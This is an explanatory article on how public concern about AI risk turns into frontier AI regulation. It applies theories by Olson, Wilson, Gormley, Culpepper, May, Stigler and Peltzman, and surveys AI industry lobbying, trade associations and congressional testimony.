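# How Public Concern About AI Risk Becomes Regulation, and How Industry Lobbying Affects When

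## Who gains, who pays, and why small groups organise more easily

Most people in the United States and Europe say in polls that they want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Yet binding rules for the most capable AI models have come late and cover few companies. Political scientists were studying such gaps between public opinion and policy long before AI, and their usual explanation starts with who gains from a rule, who pays for it, and how much each side has at stake.

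A frontier AI rule is a law or government order aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. It may apply to frontier developers, which train these models, or to compute providers, which sell the chips or rent out the data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run them.

Disclosure is the lightest kind of requirement. Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a developer must publish a safety framework that sets out the severe harms its models might cause and its measures against them. The requirement applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and take in at least $500 million a year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Stanford Law School's *California's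 "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that developers disclose only their intentions.

Incident-reporting rules require a developer to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. California allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, but its reach depends on a single definition, a weakness that the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines. Audit rules go further by having an outsider check the developer's work. Illinois requires such audits, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

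Liability rules hold a developer responsible for harm after it happens. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to do so (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it builds or releases a model. OpenAI openly favoured licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed do not include it. Chip export limits work indirectly, by restricting which foreign buyers may obtain the hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against one workaround, in which Chinese developers rented restricted chips through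 data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Only a few companies have the most at stake. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, can gain or lose a market through a single government decision. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Venture investors hold shares in many young AI companies, so a rule that slows the whole sector costs them money on many investments at once.

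Safety groups, on the other side, are non-profits that press for stricter rules and live on donations. CSIS found that some of the same groups worked on both the European code of practice and American state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropies. Legislators write the statutes, and in the United States state legislators have done most of the writing on frontier AI. Executive agencies fill in the details and enforce the statutes. The executive can also take a side before a law exists. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The public is by far the largest group and the one whose safety is at issue.

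### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest don't necessarily act together to advance it. He used the term "collective good" for a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. Laws usually provide benefits of this kind. A safety rule that makes models less dangerous protects people who never heard of it as well as those who campaigned for it. If the rule is defeated, every developer saves the cost of complying, including any that left the lobbying to others.

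One campaigner contributes very little of the total effort, so the rule will pass or fail almost regardless of what she does, and if it passes she benefits either way. If she considers only her own welfare, she does best to keep her money and let others do the work. Everyone else is in the same position, so the work does not get done. Olson thought that her dropping out would not lead others to follow, because in a large group nobody would notice one missing contribution. His best evidence was that no major state in modern history has funded itself with voluntary donations instead of taxes, despite the patriotism it can call on.

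Olson concluded that a large group can fail to organise even when all its members want the same thing and agree on how to get it. A poll in which nine people in ten favour a rule is therefore no evidence that anyone will work for it.

Small groups can overcome the free-rider problem. Suppose the whole group would gain V, one member would receive a fraction F of that gain, and securing it would cost C. That member will pay the whole cost alone if F × V is greater than C. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not secure the gain. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution makes a perceptible difference, and its members do not act unless they have some incentive besides the shared goal. Larger groups also cost more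 to organise, since somebody has to find the members, bargain with them and pay a staff.

Olson found this pattern of small groups organising in American business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, though a count of associations does not measure what they win. Olson argued that an industry is strong on questions that matter mainly to itself, but that business as a whole is another latent group. He pointed out that the National Association of Manufacturers had often failed to stop laws it opposed.

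The theory also doesn't settle which side a well-organised industry will take. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) uses Olson to warn that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that such rules protect them from new competitors. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to existing general law. OpenAI's early support for licensing is consistent with his reading, but it is equally consistent with sincere worry about the technology.

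### A worked example

In this invented example, a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and give 250 million adults a benefit worth $20 each, or $5 billion in total. The net gain to society would be $4 billion. Either side can shift the chance of passage by 10 percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbying and advertising. Smaller sums have proportionate effects, so each dollar shifts the chance by one in a hundred million.

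For a single firm, a 10-point cut in the chance of passage is worth a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million. It would therefore spend the $10 million even if its four rivals gave nothing. In Olson's terms, F (one fifth) exceeds C/V (one tenth), so the group is privileged. If the five firms split the bill, each pays $2 million for an expected saving of $20 million. They would keep spending until another dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of protection. No firm would spend more than the $200 million it stands to lose, and returns would normally diminish long before that.

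The adults have more at stake as a group. Raising their chance of getting $20 each by ten percentage points is worth $500 million to them, and they could buy that increase for 4 cents per adult. But an adult who gives a dollar raises that chance by one in a hundred million, which is worth a fifty-thousandth of a cent to her, so it is rational for her to give nothing.

The result does not depend on each adult's benefit being as small as $20. Suppose the rule instead cuts each adult's risk of death by one in 10,000, and each adult values that cut at $1,000. The rule then saves 25,000 lives, worth $250 billion in total, at the same $1 billion cost.

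| | One firm, $200 million at stake | One adult, $20 at stake | One adult, $1,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at stake for the group | $1 billion | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| Return to the whole group on $1 of campaigning | $10 | $50 | $2,500 |
| Return to the one who spends it | $2 | $0.0000002 | $0.00001 |

The adult's return has risen fiftyfold, to a thousandth of a cent. Her return is her stake in the rule multiplied by the difference her dollar makes, and only the stake has grown. She would need a stake of $100 million for the dollar to pay for itself. An interest can therefore be diffuse, meaning spread over many people, even when each person's share is large. The firms' interest is concentrated because a few firms each have much to win or lose.

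Olson allowed for an exception that bears on AI. If a benefit is infinite, or too large to calculate, even a tiny share of it may exceed what a person gives up to help. He had utopian movements in mind, and thought religious groups might fit too. The exception would cover someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss, but not someone who would pay at most $1,000 to be rid of the risk.

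Olson's argument is weaker for unselfish people. He thought they too would hold back, since a sacrifice with no perceptible effect is like fighting a flood with a pail. But an imperceptible effect on each of 250 million people can add up to a large one. A donor who values everyone's safety as much as her own gets $2,500 of benefit for each dollar, as the middle row of the table shows. Olson conceded that his theory was not sufficient for philanthropic lobbies, and safety groups are largely of that type. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver later added that a larger population is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay for a public good alone. A handful of committed donors can therefore fund an organisation, though this does not lead the rest of the public to campaign.

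Large groups can also organise through what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties for those who don't contribute. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly for its technical advice, and their membership gave the Bureau influence when it lobbied. Safety groups can offer few such incentives, because a safer model benefits members and non-members alike.

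### Preemption

The industry wants federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption is a collective good in Olson's sense, because a single statute could relieve every developer of the state rules, whether or not it had lobbied for the change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) presents arguments for and against it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues for one consistent national standard, saying that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, answers that states must be free to respond as the technology changes, and objects to even a three-year freeze.

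The form of federal preemption matters as much as the principle. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order is not a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that a president can preempt state law at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Representative Lori Trahan for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. This would make preemption much less attractive to developers that want a single set of rules.

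### Opinion, weight and action

Olson's argument separates having an opinion on an issue, giving it weight and acting on it, which accounts of public pressure often conflate. Having an opinion takes no effort, and a person can favour mandatory audits only while answering a poll. Giving the issue weight means letting it count against other concerns, such as prices or health care, when they conflict. Political scientists call this weight salience, and it can be low even when support is nearly unanimous. Acting takes time or money, which gives people an incentive to leave the work to others.

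Voting is a borderline case for Olson's argument because, as he observed, it takes so little effort that many people do it without weighing the return. He quoted Samuel Johnson's claim that the English of the eighteenth century would have voted twenty to one to restore the exiled Stuart kings, but would not have given twenty shillings to bring it about. Voting is therefore the one tool that a latent group uses readily. But a voter casts one ballot for a candidate's whole programme, and if she agrees with the safety groups but votes on prices, her legislator has no reason to act on her view of AI. An exit poll that asks what influenced people's choice, as NBC's did in November 2026 for AI and data centres together, therefore measures whether an issue affects votes, which a question about support for regulation does not.

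A voter also has little reason to study the details of a bill. Olson made the same point about large meetings, where participants who expect to have no effect on the outcome do not read the papers. A voter may learn that an AI safety bill passed, but someone whose employer has $200 million at stake has more reason to check whether it still contained an audit requirement.

Donating money is the other common form of action, and American election law lets large donors give through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The five firms in the example could fund one with a single donation each. The 250 million adults could match the firms' total by giving a few cents each, but someone would first have to persuade them to do it.

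## Four ways of sorting policy conflicts, and what each predicts

Olson explained why a few firms organise more easily than millions of voters, but well-organised firms do not always win. In the 1960s the US Congress passed automobile safety laws over the objections of organised business groups. Political scientists have tried to predict which disputes will end that way. They sort a proposed rule by its policy environment, meaning who gains from it, who loses and who is following the issue, and predict the politics from the category. Economists have approached the same problem by modelling an official who weighs industry support against votes.

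### Lowi's policy types

The political scientist Theodore Lowi started this line of work in 1964 by arguing that the kind of policy determines the kind of politics around it. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, traces the scheme to Lowi's view that the most important fact about government is that it coerces. Lowi sorted policies by how immediate the coercion is and whether it acts on individual conduct or on the conditions in which people act. Distributive policies, such as subsidies and tariffs granted case by case, coerce only remotely, and each recipient lobbies for itself. Regulatory policies threaten particular wrongdoers, such as fraudulent advertisers, and lead to bargaining between interest groups. Redistributive policies change the conditions for everyone, as a rise in interest rates does, and set large, stable blocs against each other. Constituent policies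 reorganise the government, and Lowi linked them to the rise of the American party system.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, found these types too hard to tell apart, since many policies fit more than one. He also gave the automobile safety laws as an example of regulation where the organised side lost, rather than striking a bargain with other groups.

### Wilson: who expects to gain and who expects to pay

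Wilson replaced Lowi's categories by asking whether a policy's benefits go to a few people or to many, and whether its costs fall on a few or on many. He proposed the scheme in 1973 and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine regulatory programmes. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies and test the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries steer the rules and regulators meant to control them. Wilson found the theory much too simple. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as helpful as a single explanation of disease, according to *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of the book.

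In client politics, a few people gain and many pay a little each, so the beneficiaries have good reason to lobby and the payers hardly notice. Wilson expected the result to be something like a monopoly, in which the industry uses the rule to keep competitors out, gains strong influence over the agency that enforces it, and avoids publicity that might lead the payers to organise. American airline regulation worked much like this for four decades, until 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted entry and controlled fares, and DeLong reports that it saw the bankruptcy of a major carrier, rather than inflated fares, as the disaster to avoid.

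Interest-group politics arises when a policy helps one small group and harms another, as when unions and employers fight over what counts as an unfair labour practice. Both sides organise, and neither can dominate permanently. The law resembles a contract that each side keeps trying to renegotiate, often in court.

In majoritarian politics nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone benefits, as with Social Security, the American public pension. No small group has a special reason to fight, so the outcome depends on broad public opinion. Wilson left this case out of an early study because it involved so little conflict of interest. Gustavsson suggests that such policies work like insurance, and that they become controversial only when people disagree about the proper scope of government.

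Entrepreneurial politics arises when a policy benefits many people and burdens a few. Automobile safety is the standard example, since a handful of manufacturers had to make changes that protected everyone on the road. Olson's reasoning suggests that proposals of this kind should usually fail.

A policy's category depends on what people believe about its costs and benefits. Houghton Mifflin's *Chapter 17 Policy Making* (2025), a set of textbook slides that uses Wilson's four categories, defines a cost as any burden, monetary or not, that people must bear or expect to bear. It defines a benefit in the same way. A firm that expects a rule to ruin it will therefore fight the rule even if the true cost would be trivial, and people who have never heard of a danger will not campaign for protection from it. Campaigners can also move an issue from one category to another without changing the bill.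 For instance, opponents of a tax on a few large companies can argue that the companies will pass it on to all their customers. If voters believe this, they will see the cost as diffuse rather than concentrated.

This reliance on belief makes the scheme harder to apply. Gustavsson's example is a Swedish dispute over whether some taxpayers should pay a marginal rate of 60 or 65 per cent. Either rate takes from the few and gives to the many when compared with having no income tax, but a cut from the existing rate benefits a few people at the majority's expense, which is how the politicians involved see it. The law professor Peter Schuck raised the separate problem that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which DeLong considers crucial.

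### Why diffuse benefits need an entrepreneur

A law with diffuse benefits needs someone to do the work that its beneficiaries have little incentive to do themselves. Political scientists call this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in a particular proposal. A legislator may do this for votes or fame, and a campaigner may do it out of belief in the cause, so neither needs a large personal share of the public benefit. Wilson thought legislators had much to gain and little to lose by drawing public attention to such issues.

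Scandals make it easier to get that attention. Wilson argued that organised groups can rarely persuade people on their own that the government should deal with something people consider private. He thought this took a dramatic event, extraordinary leadership, new people in power or the gradual spread of ideas through the media. A scandal also supplies a culprit, which matters because entrepreneurs usually direct their proposals against an "evil", if possible a particular company or industry. The campaigner Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, but the issue became a much bigger story in March 1966, when General Motors admitted that it had hired private detectives to investigate him. President Johnson signed the safety law that September.

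Wilson expected laws passed this way to contain few concessions to the industry, because an entrepreneur who compromises with it weakens the moral appeal that holds the campaign together. He also thought the campaign would shape the remedy as much as any analysis of the problem would.

Entrepreneurs do not have to rouse the public every time. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, uses the political scientist Douglas Arnold's idea of "inattentive publics", voters who care about an issue but do not follow it. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, the media spread the labels, and candidates used them against sitting members. After he succeeded a few times, the label alone worried legislators. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records.

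Some companies may join the entrepreneur's side. Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed. Melnick argues that the companies are usually the junior partners. American producers of ozone-damaging chemicals endorsed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted those chemicals, only after they realised they could profit from it.

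Enforcement is a separate contest. In 1955 Marver Bernstein argued that the public soon loses interest and that the agency, left alone with the industry, gradually gives in. Melnick considers this account seriously incomplete. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew the argument, and they wrote environmental statutes that set strict deadlines and gave citizens a right to sue. Studies that Melnick cites found that the Environmental Protection Agency remained adversarial toward the industries it regulated.

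### Schemes based on salience

Wilson's two questions are about stakes, but other scholars started from salience. In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley combined salience with technical complexity, or how much specialist knowledge someone needs to follow the issue. Salience gives politicians a reason to step in, and complexity makes them depend on experts when they do.

Salient but simple issues, such as a ban on smoking in restaurants, produce "hearing room politics", in which politicians and citizens' groups argue in public. Salient and complex issues, such as the approval of new drugs, produce "operating room politics", in which politicians get involved but specialists do most of the detailed work. Complex issues that few people notice, such as the financial reserves insurers must hold, produce "board room politics", in which companies and officials largely settle the issues between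 themselves. Issues that are neither salient nor complex produce "street-level politics", in which front-line officials such as restaurant inspectors have wide discretion.

This scheme separates cases that Wilson's groups together. Rules on drugs and rules on insurers' reserves both impose costs on a limited number of companies to protect a large public, but voters watch drug rules much more closely.

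In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Culpepper argued that this was because few voters cared. A politician would win hardly any votes by spending months learning takeover law, so she has reason to defer to managers, who already know the subject. Journalists often rely on the managers too. Culpepper used the term "quiet politics" for cases like this, where business has the advantage because the public pays little attention. Once the public pays attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to learn about it, and a party can gain votes by opposing business.

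Culpepper's second axis is whether decision-making is formal, as when a legislature passes a statute, or informal, as when companies agree on a voluntary code. When salience is low, informal decision-making is "private interest governance", in which businesses write their own rules, such as codes of conduct for takeovers. Formal decision-making is "bureaucratic network negotiation" between officials and lobbyists, which is how governments settle many details of financial regulation. When salience is high, informal decision-making becomes "social partnership", as in national wage agreements between unions and employers, and formal decision-making becomes "partisan contestation", as when parties fight over limits on executive pay.

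The schemes differ on how much an industry's technical knowledge matters once an issue becomes salient. In Gormley's, it stays valuable because politicians still need it. Culpepper expected it to count for much less once voters were watching. But high salience does not guarantee a new law. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an interview with Culpepper and Taeku Lee about a later book, describes how corporate scandals can often mobilise the public against big business, though their record of changing policy is mixed, especially in the United States.

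### May: policies without publics

In 1991 the political scientist Peter May asked whether a policy has a "public", by which he meant organised groups that follow the issue and press their views on it. A policy can affect millions of people and still have no public in this sense. Farm support has several such groups, including farmers' associations and food companies, and anyone who drafts a farm bill has to find terms they will tolerate.

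Millions of Californians would benefit from stronger buildings, but few join a group to demand them, so engineers, scientists and officials do most of the work on earthquake preparedness. They may face little opposition, but they also have little support, and an official who neglects the policy suffers no political harm until the next earthquake. Using Wilson's scheme, we would look for someone who might arouse voters. May's scheme suggests that experts can sometimes get a modest measure passed without arousing anyone, but that few people will then defend it when money runs short.

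### Stigler and Peltzman: what a favour costs in votes

The economist George Stigler's central claim, published in 1971 and quoted by Dickinson in the case against new AI laws, was that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler imagined something like an auction, in which groups bid votes and money for the right to take wealth from everyone else, and politicians supply regulation to the highest bidders. Small groups tend to win, for much the same reasons that Olson gave.

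Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned this argument into mathematics. Peltzman's "regulator" is any official or candidate who needs political support, and she chooses whom to favour so as to make her majority, M, as large as possible:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number in the group she favours. The term f is the net probability that a member of that group will support her, and h is the net probability that someone outside it, who pays for the favour, will oppose her. The first product is the support she gains from the favour, and the second is the support she loses.

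The probability f rises with g, the net gain to each member of the favoured group:

g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

T is the total wealth that the group receives, K is what it spends on campaigns and lobbying to reduce opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising n people. Adding members brings more potential votes but leaves less for each person, so each is less likely to give their support. The probability h rises with the rate at which the policy "taxes" the losers, and falls as the group spends more on persuading each of them. The tax can be a higher price. For a safety rule, we can treat the tax as the risk that people still bear when the rule is weak.

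Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator grants a favour that benefits 1,000 people in an electorate of one million, and 900 of them support her because of it. If one in 2,000 of the other 999,000 voters opposes her over it, she loses about 500 votes, fewer than she gains. If voters become more attentive and one in 500 opposes her, she loses about 2,000, more than she gains. She breaks even when about one in 1,100 of the other voters opposes her.

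A regulator who expects this can adjust the favour. The more sharply voters react to an increase in the tax, the lower the tax she will choose, other things being equal. Peltzman also showed that stronger opposition enlarges the winning group, because the regulator spares some of the people who would have paid; she might give one group of customers a subsidised price, for instance. Even an industry that receives all the benefits of a policy gets less than it would if the regulator could ignore its opponents.

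Peltzman's more general version does not assume a single winner. The regulator sets a price for the industry's product, knowing that higher profits win her support from producers and that higher prices lose her support from consumers. At the price that suits her best,

a × b = c

where a is the support she gains for each extra dollar of industry profit, b is the extra profit from a small price rise, and c is the support she loses through the same price rise. When voters pay more attention, c increases, and she lowers the price until the two sides are equal again. The industry gets everything it wants only if consumers do not react at all to a further price rise, and consumers get everything only if extra profits win no support. In all other cases the regulator gives something to each side.

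The model also has implications for timing. A growing industry gives the regulator more wealth to share out. Peltzman observed that new regulation had often arrived in fast-growing industries, including electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century and automobiles and drugs in the 1960s. He expected the political gain from regulating to be smaller in an oligopoly, where a few firms already charge a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, and he expected regulation to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions.

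A theory of why industries obtain regulation should also explain why they lose it. In *What caused airline deregulation*, McDonnell describes a rival account by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in which politicians used public hearings to attack regulators for protecting the industry, and reformers drew on economists' work. Wilson also thought that ideas had an influence of their own. Peltzman's equations account for ideas only through their effect on how people vote.

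### Predictions for a frontier AI rule

None of these schemes was built for frontier AI, so the predictions in the table are inferences from how the schemes work. Except where the table mentions preemption, the predictions concern a rule, such as compulsory outside audits before a model's release, that would make a few frontier developers pay to reduce a risk to the public. Federal preemption that didn't replace the state rules would count as client politics if people saw the benefit as going to developers and the burden as spread across the public.

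Several of the predictions depend on salience, or how much attention the public is paying. Researchers have to measure it separately from the outcome, because otherwise they could explain any victory or defeat for the developers by inferring salience from the result. A law's content also helps distinguish the theories better than the fact that it passed. Wilson's scheme and Peltzman's model both allow a safety rule to pass after a scandal, but Wilson expected such a rule to contain few concessions to the industry, while Peltzman's regulator would normally give the industry part of what it wanted.

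| Scheme and condition | Who wins | How broad the rule is | When it passes | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: safety rule (entrepreneurial politics) | The public, if an entrepreneur mobilises it; otherwise developers | Broad, with few concessions | After a scandal or other dramatic event | A strict rule passes with no entrepreneur and no public pressure, or an entrepreneur's rule passes full of concessions |
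| Wilson: preemption with no federal safety rule (client politics) | Developers | Frees developers from most state rules | While few voters are watching | The bill fails although few voters are watching |
| Gormley: low salience, high complexity | Developers and specialist officials | Narrow and technical | At any time, without a public event | Legislators overrule developers' experts while the public pays no attention |
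| Gormley: high salience, high complexity | Politicians set the aims, and experts settle the terms | Broad in its aims, with the details left to experts | After salience rises | Legislators write the technical details without relying on experts |
| Culpepper: low salience | Developers, whichever party governs | A voluntary code, or a narrow rule negotiated with officials | When developers accept it | Developers lose while salience is low |
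| Culpepper: high salience | Depends on party competition; developers lose their usual advantage | Broader, if set by statute | While salience is high | Developers keep their usual advantage while salience stays high |
| May: no organised public | Experts and officials, with little opposition | Modest, with weak enforcement | When officials see an opening, often after a disaster | A strict rule passes, and officials enforce it, though no organised group demands it |
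| May: organised groups on both sides | Neither side outright | A compromise | After the groups have bargained | One side gets everything it asked for |
| Stigler | Established developers | Broad enough to burden new competitors | When established developers want it | A rule passes that they opposed and that lowers their profits |
| Peltzman | Each side in part | Stricter as voters pay more attention | As the industry grows and voters become more attentive | Voters become more attentive, but the terms do not move in their favour |

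## How developers and chip suppliers reach the people who write rules

Culpepper and Gormley both expected companies to do best when officials depend on them for knowledge. To use that advantage, a company has to tell the people writing the rules what it knows or wants. Outside elections, frontier developers and compute providers do this through lobbyists, trade associations, testimony, written comments, former officials they hire and direct contact with political leaders.

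### An early study of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them American, in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so neither a bad law that no company sought nor a good law that companies lobbied for would count.

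Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that the country would end up with weak rules or none. This differs from Stigler's theory, in which established firms want regulation because it burdens new competitors. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

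Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. For example, a company may argue that regulation would help China, or publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators then use as the starting point for a law. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. "Information management", which includes withholding facts about a model that an official would need, came up in 9. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in 7, as did influence over the media.

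These figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, not how much the channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law.

### Lobbyists and their budgets

Companies pay lobbyists mainly to meet legislators' staff, explain how a clause would affect the company and offer replacement wording. Legislative offices need this help because members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works like a subsidy to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. If they are right, lobbying achieves little where a company has no allies among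 legislators.

More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. They came from nearly every sector, including health care and finance. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* counts 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. By contrast, groups concerned with AI governance and civil rights typically have lobbying budgets in the low six figures, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

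Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which puts Amazon at $17.89 million, Alphabet at $13.10 million and Microsoft at $9.36 million. Frontier developers that focus on AI spend less, but their lobbying budgets are growing faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

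The table combines figures from that article with later ones from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The amounts are only roughly comparable because they cover different quarters.

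| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Amazon | First | $4.4 million | Axios |
| Google | Second | $3.57 million | Axios |
| Microsoft | Second | $2.69 million | Axios |
| Nvidia | Third | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | Third | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| Oracle | Second | $2 million | *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* |
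| OpenAI | Third | $1.53 million | Infobae |

Totals from these filings can conflict. POGO puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, but the three amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it does not explain why the totals differ by $1.7 million.

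The totals also cover everything a company lobbies on. Axios reports that in the second quarter Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency. A company has to list the subjects it lobbies on but not its position on each provision, so a filing that mentions a safety bill may come from a supporter or an opponent. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that declared spending doesn't show that a company got what it wanted. Federal totals exclude election donations, advertising and grants to universities. They also generally exclude lobbying of state governments, whose legislatures have passed the frontier AI laws.

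Lobbying spending is tiny compared with the stakes, since Nvidia alone is worth about $6 trillion. On Olson's reasoning, this suggests that extra lobbyists soon stop adding much influence, perhaps because legislators' staff have limited time for meetings.

### Trade associations

Member companies pay dues to a trade association and agree on a common position, which the association presents to officials as what the industry wants. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the appearance of industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments so often defer to it. A congressional staffer said the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Others thought the largest members had the most say in what an association called the industry's view.

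An association also lets its members oppose a bill without using their own names. This may be useful to developers that support regulation in public, since Wei and colleagues report that many of them are much less supportive in private.

An association's spending appears under its own name, not its members'. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data-centre developers, spent $123,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. Associations also spend money on publicity. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned an association's $25 million advertising campaign about beneficial uses of AI.

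Lobbying through a trade association works poorly when its members disagree. The association must then either say nothing or take a position too general to guide a legislator on a particular clause.

### Testimony

A hearing gives an executive hours with legislators who may write the law, and it gives the legislators information about the subject and some news coverage. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the statements by theme and looked for ideas that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but elsewhere puts the number of witnesses at 21.

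Leach found three such ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values and needed light rules to stay ahead of China. Caveats sometimes disappeared as an idea spread. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Blumenthal also doubted that a pause in development would ever happen, although some experts had called for one.

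The study is stronger evidence that senators and executives used similar language than that the senators learned it from the executives. In one of Leach's examples, Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, both used the image of a genie out of its bottle, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. A stronger test would compare what senators said before and after they heard from the industry.

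Executives who testify do not always get the law they ask for. Congress never passed the licensing law that OpenAI favoured in the year Altman testified, for example.

### Comments on draft rules

Before an American federal agency finishes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, let anyone comment in writing, and consider the comments. Agencies also invite comments earlier, when they are only gathering information. Commenters supply arguments and evidence that can help the agency improve the rule and defend it in court.

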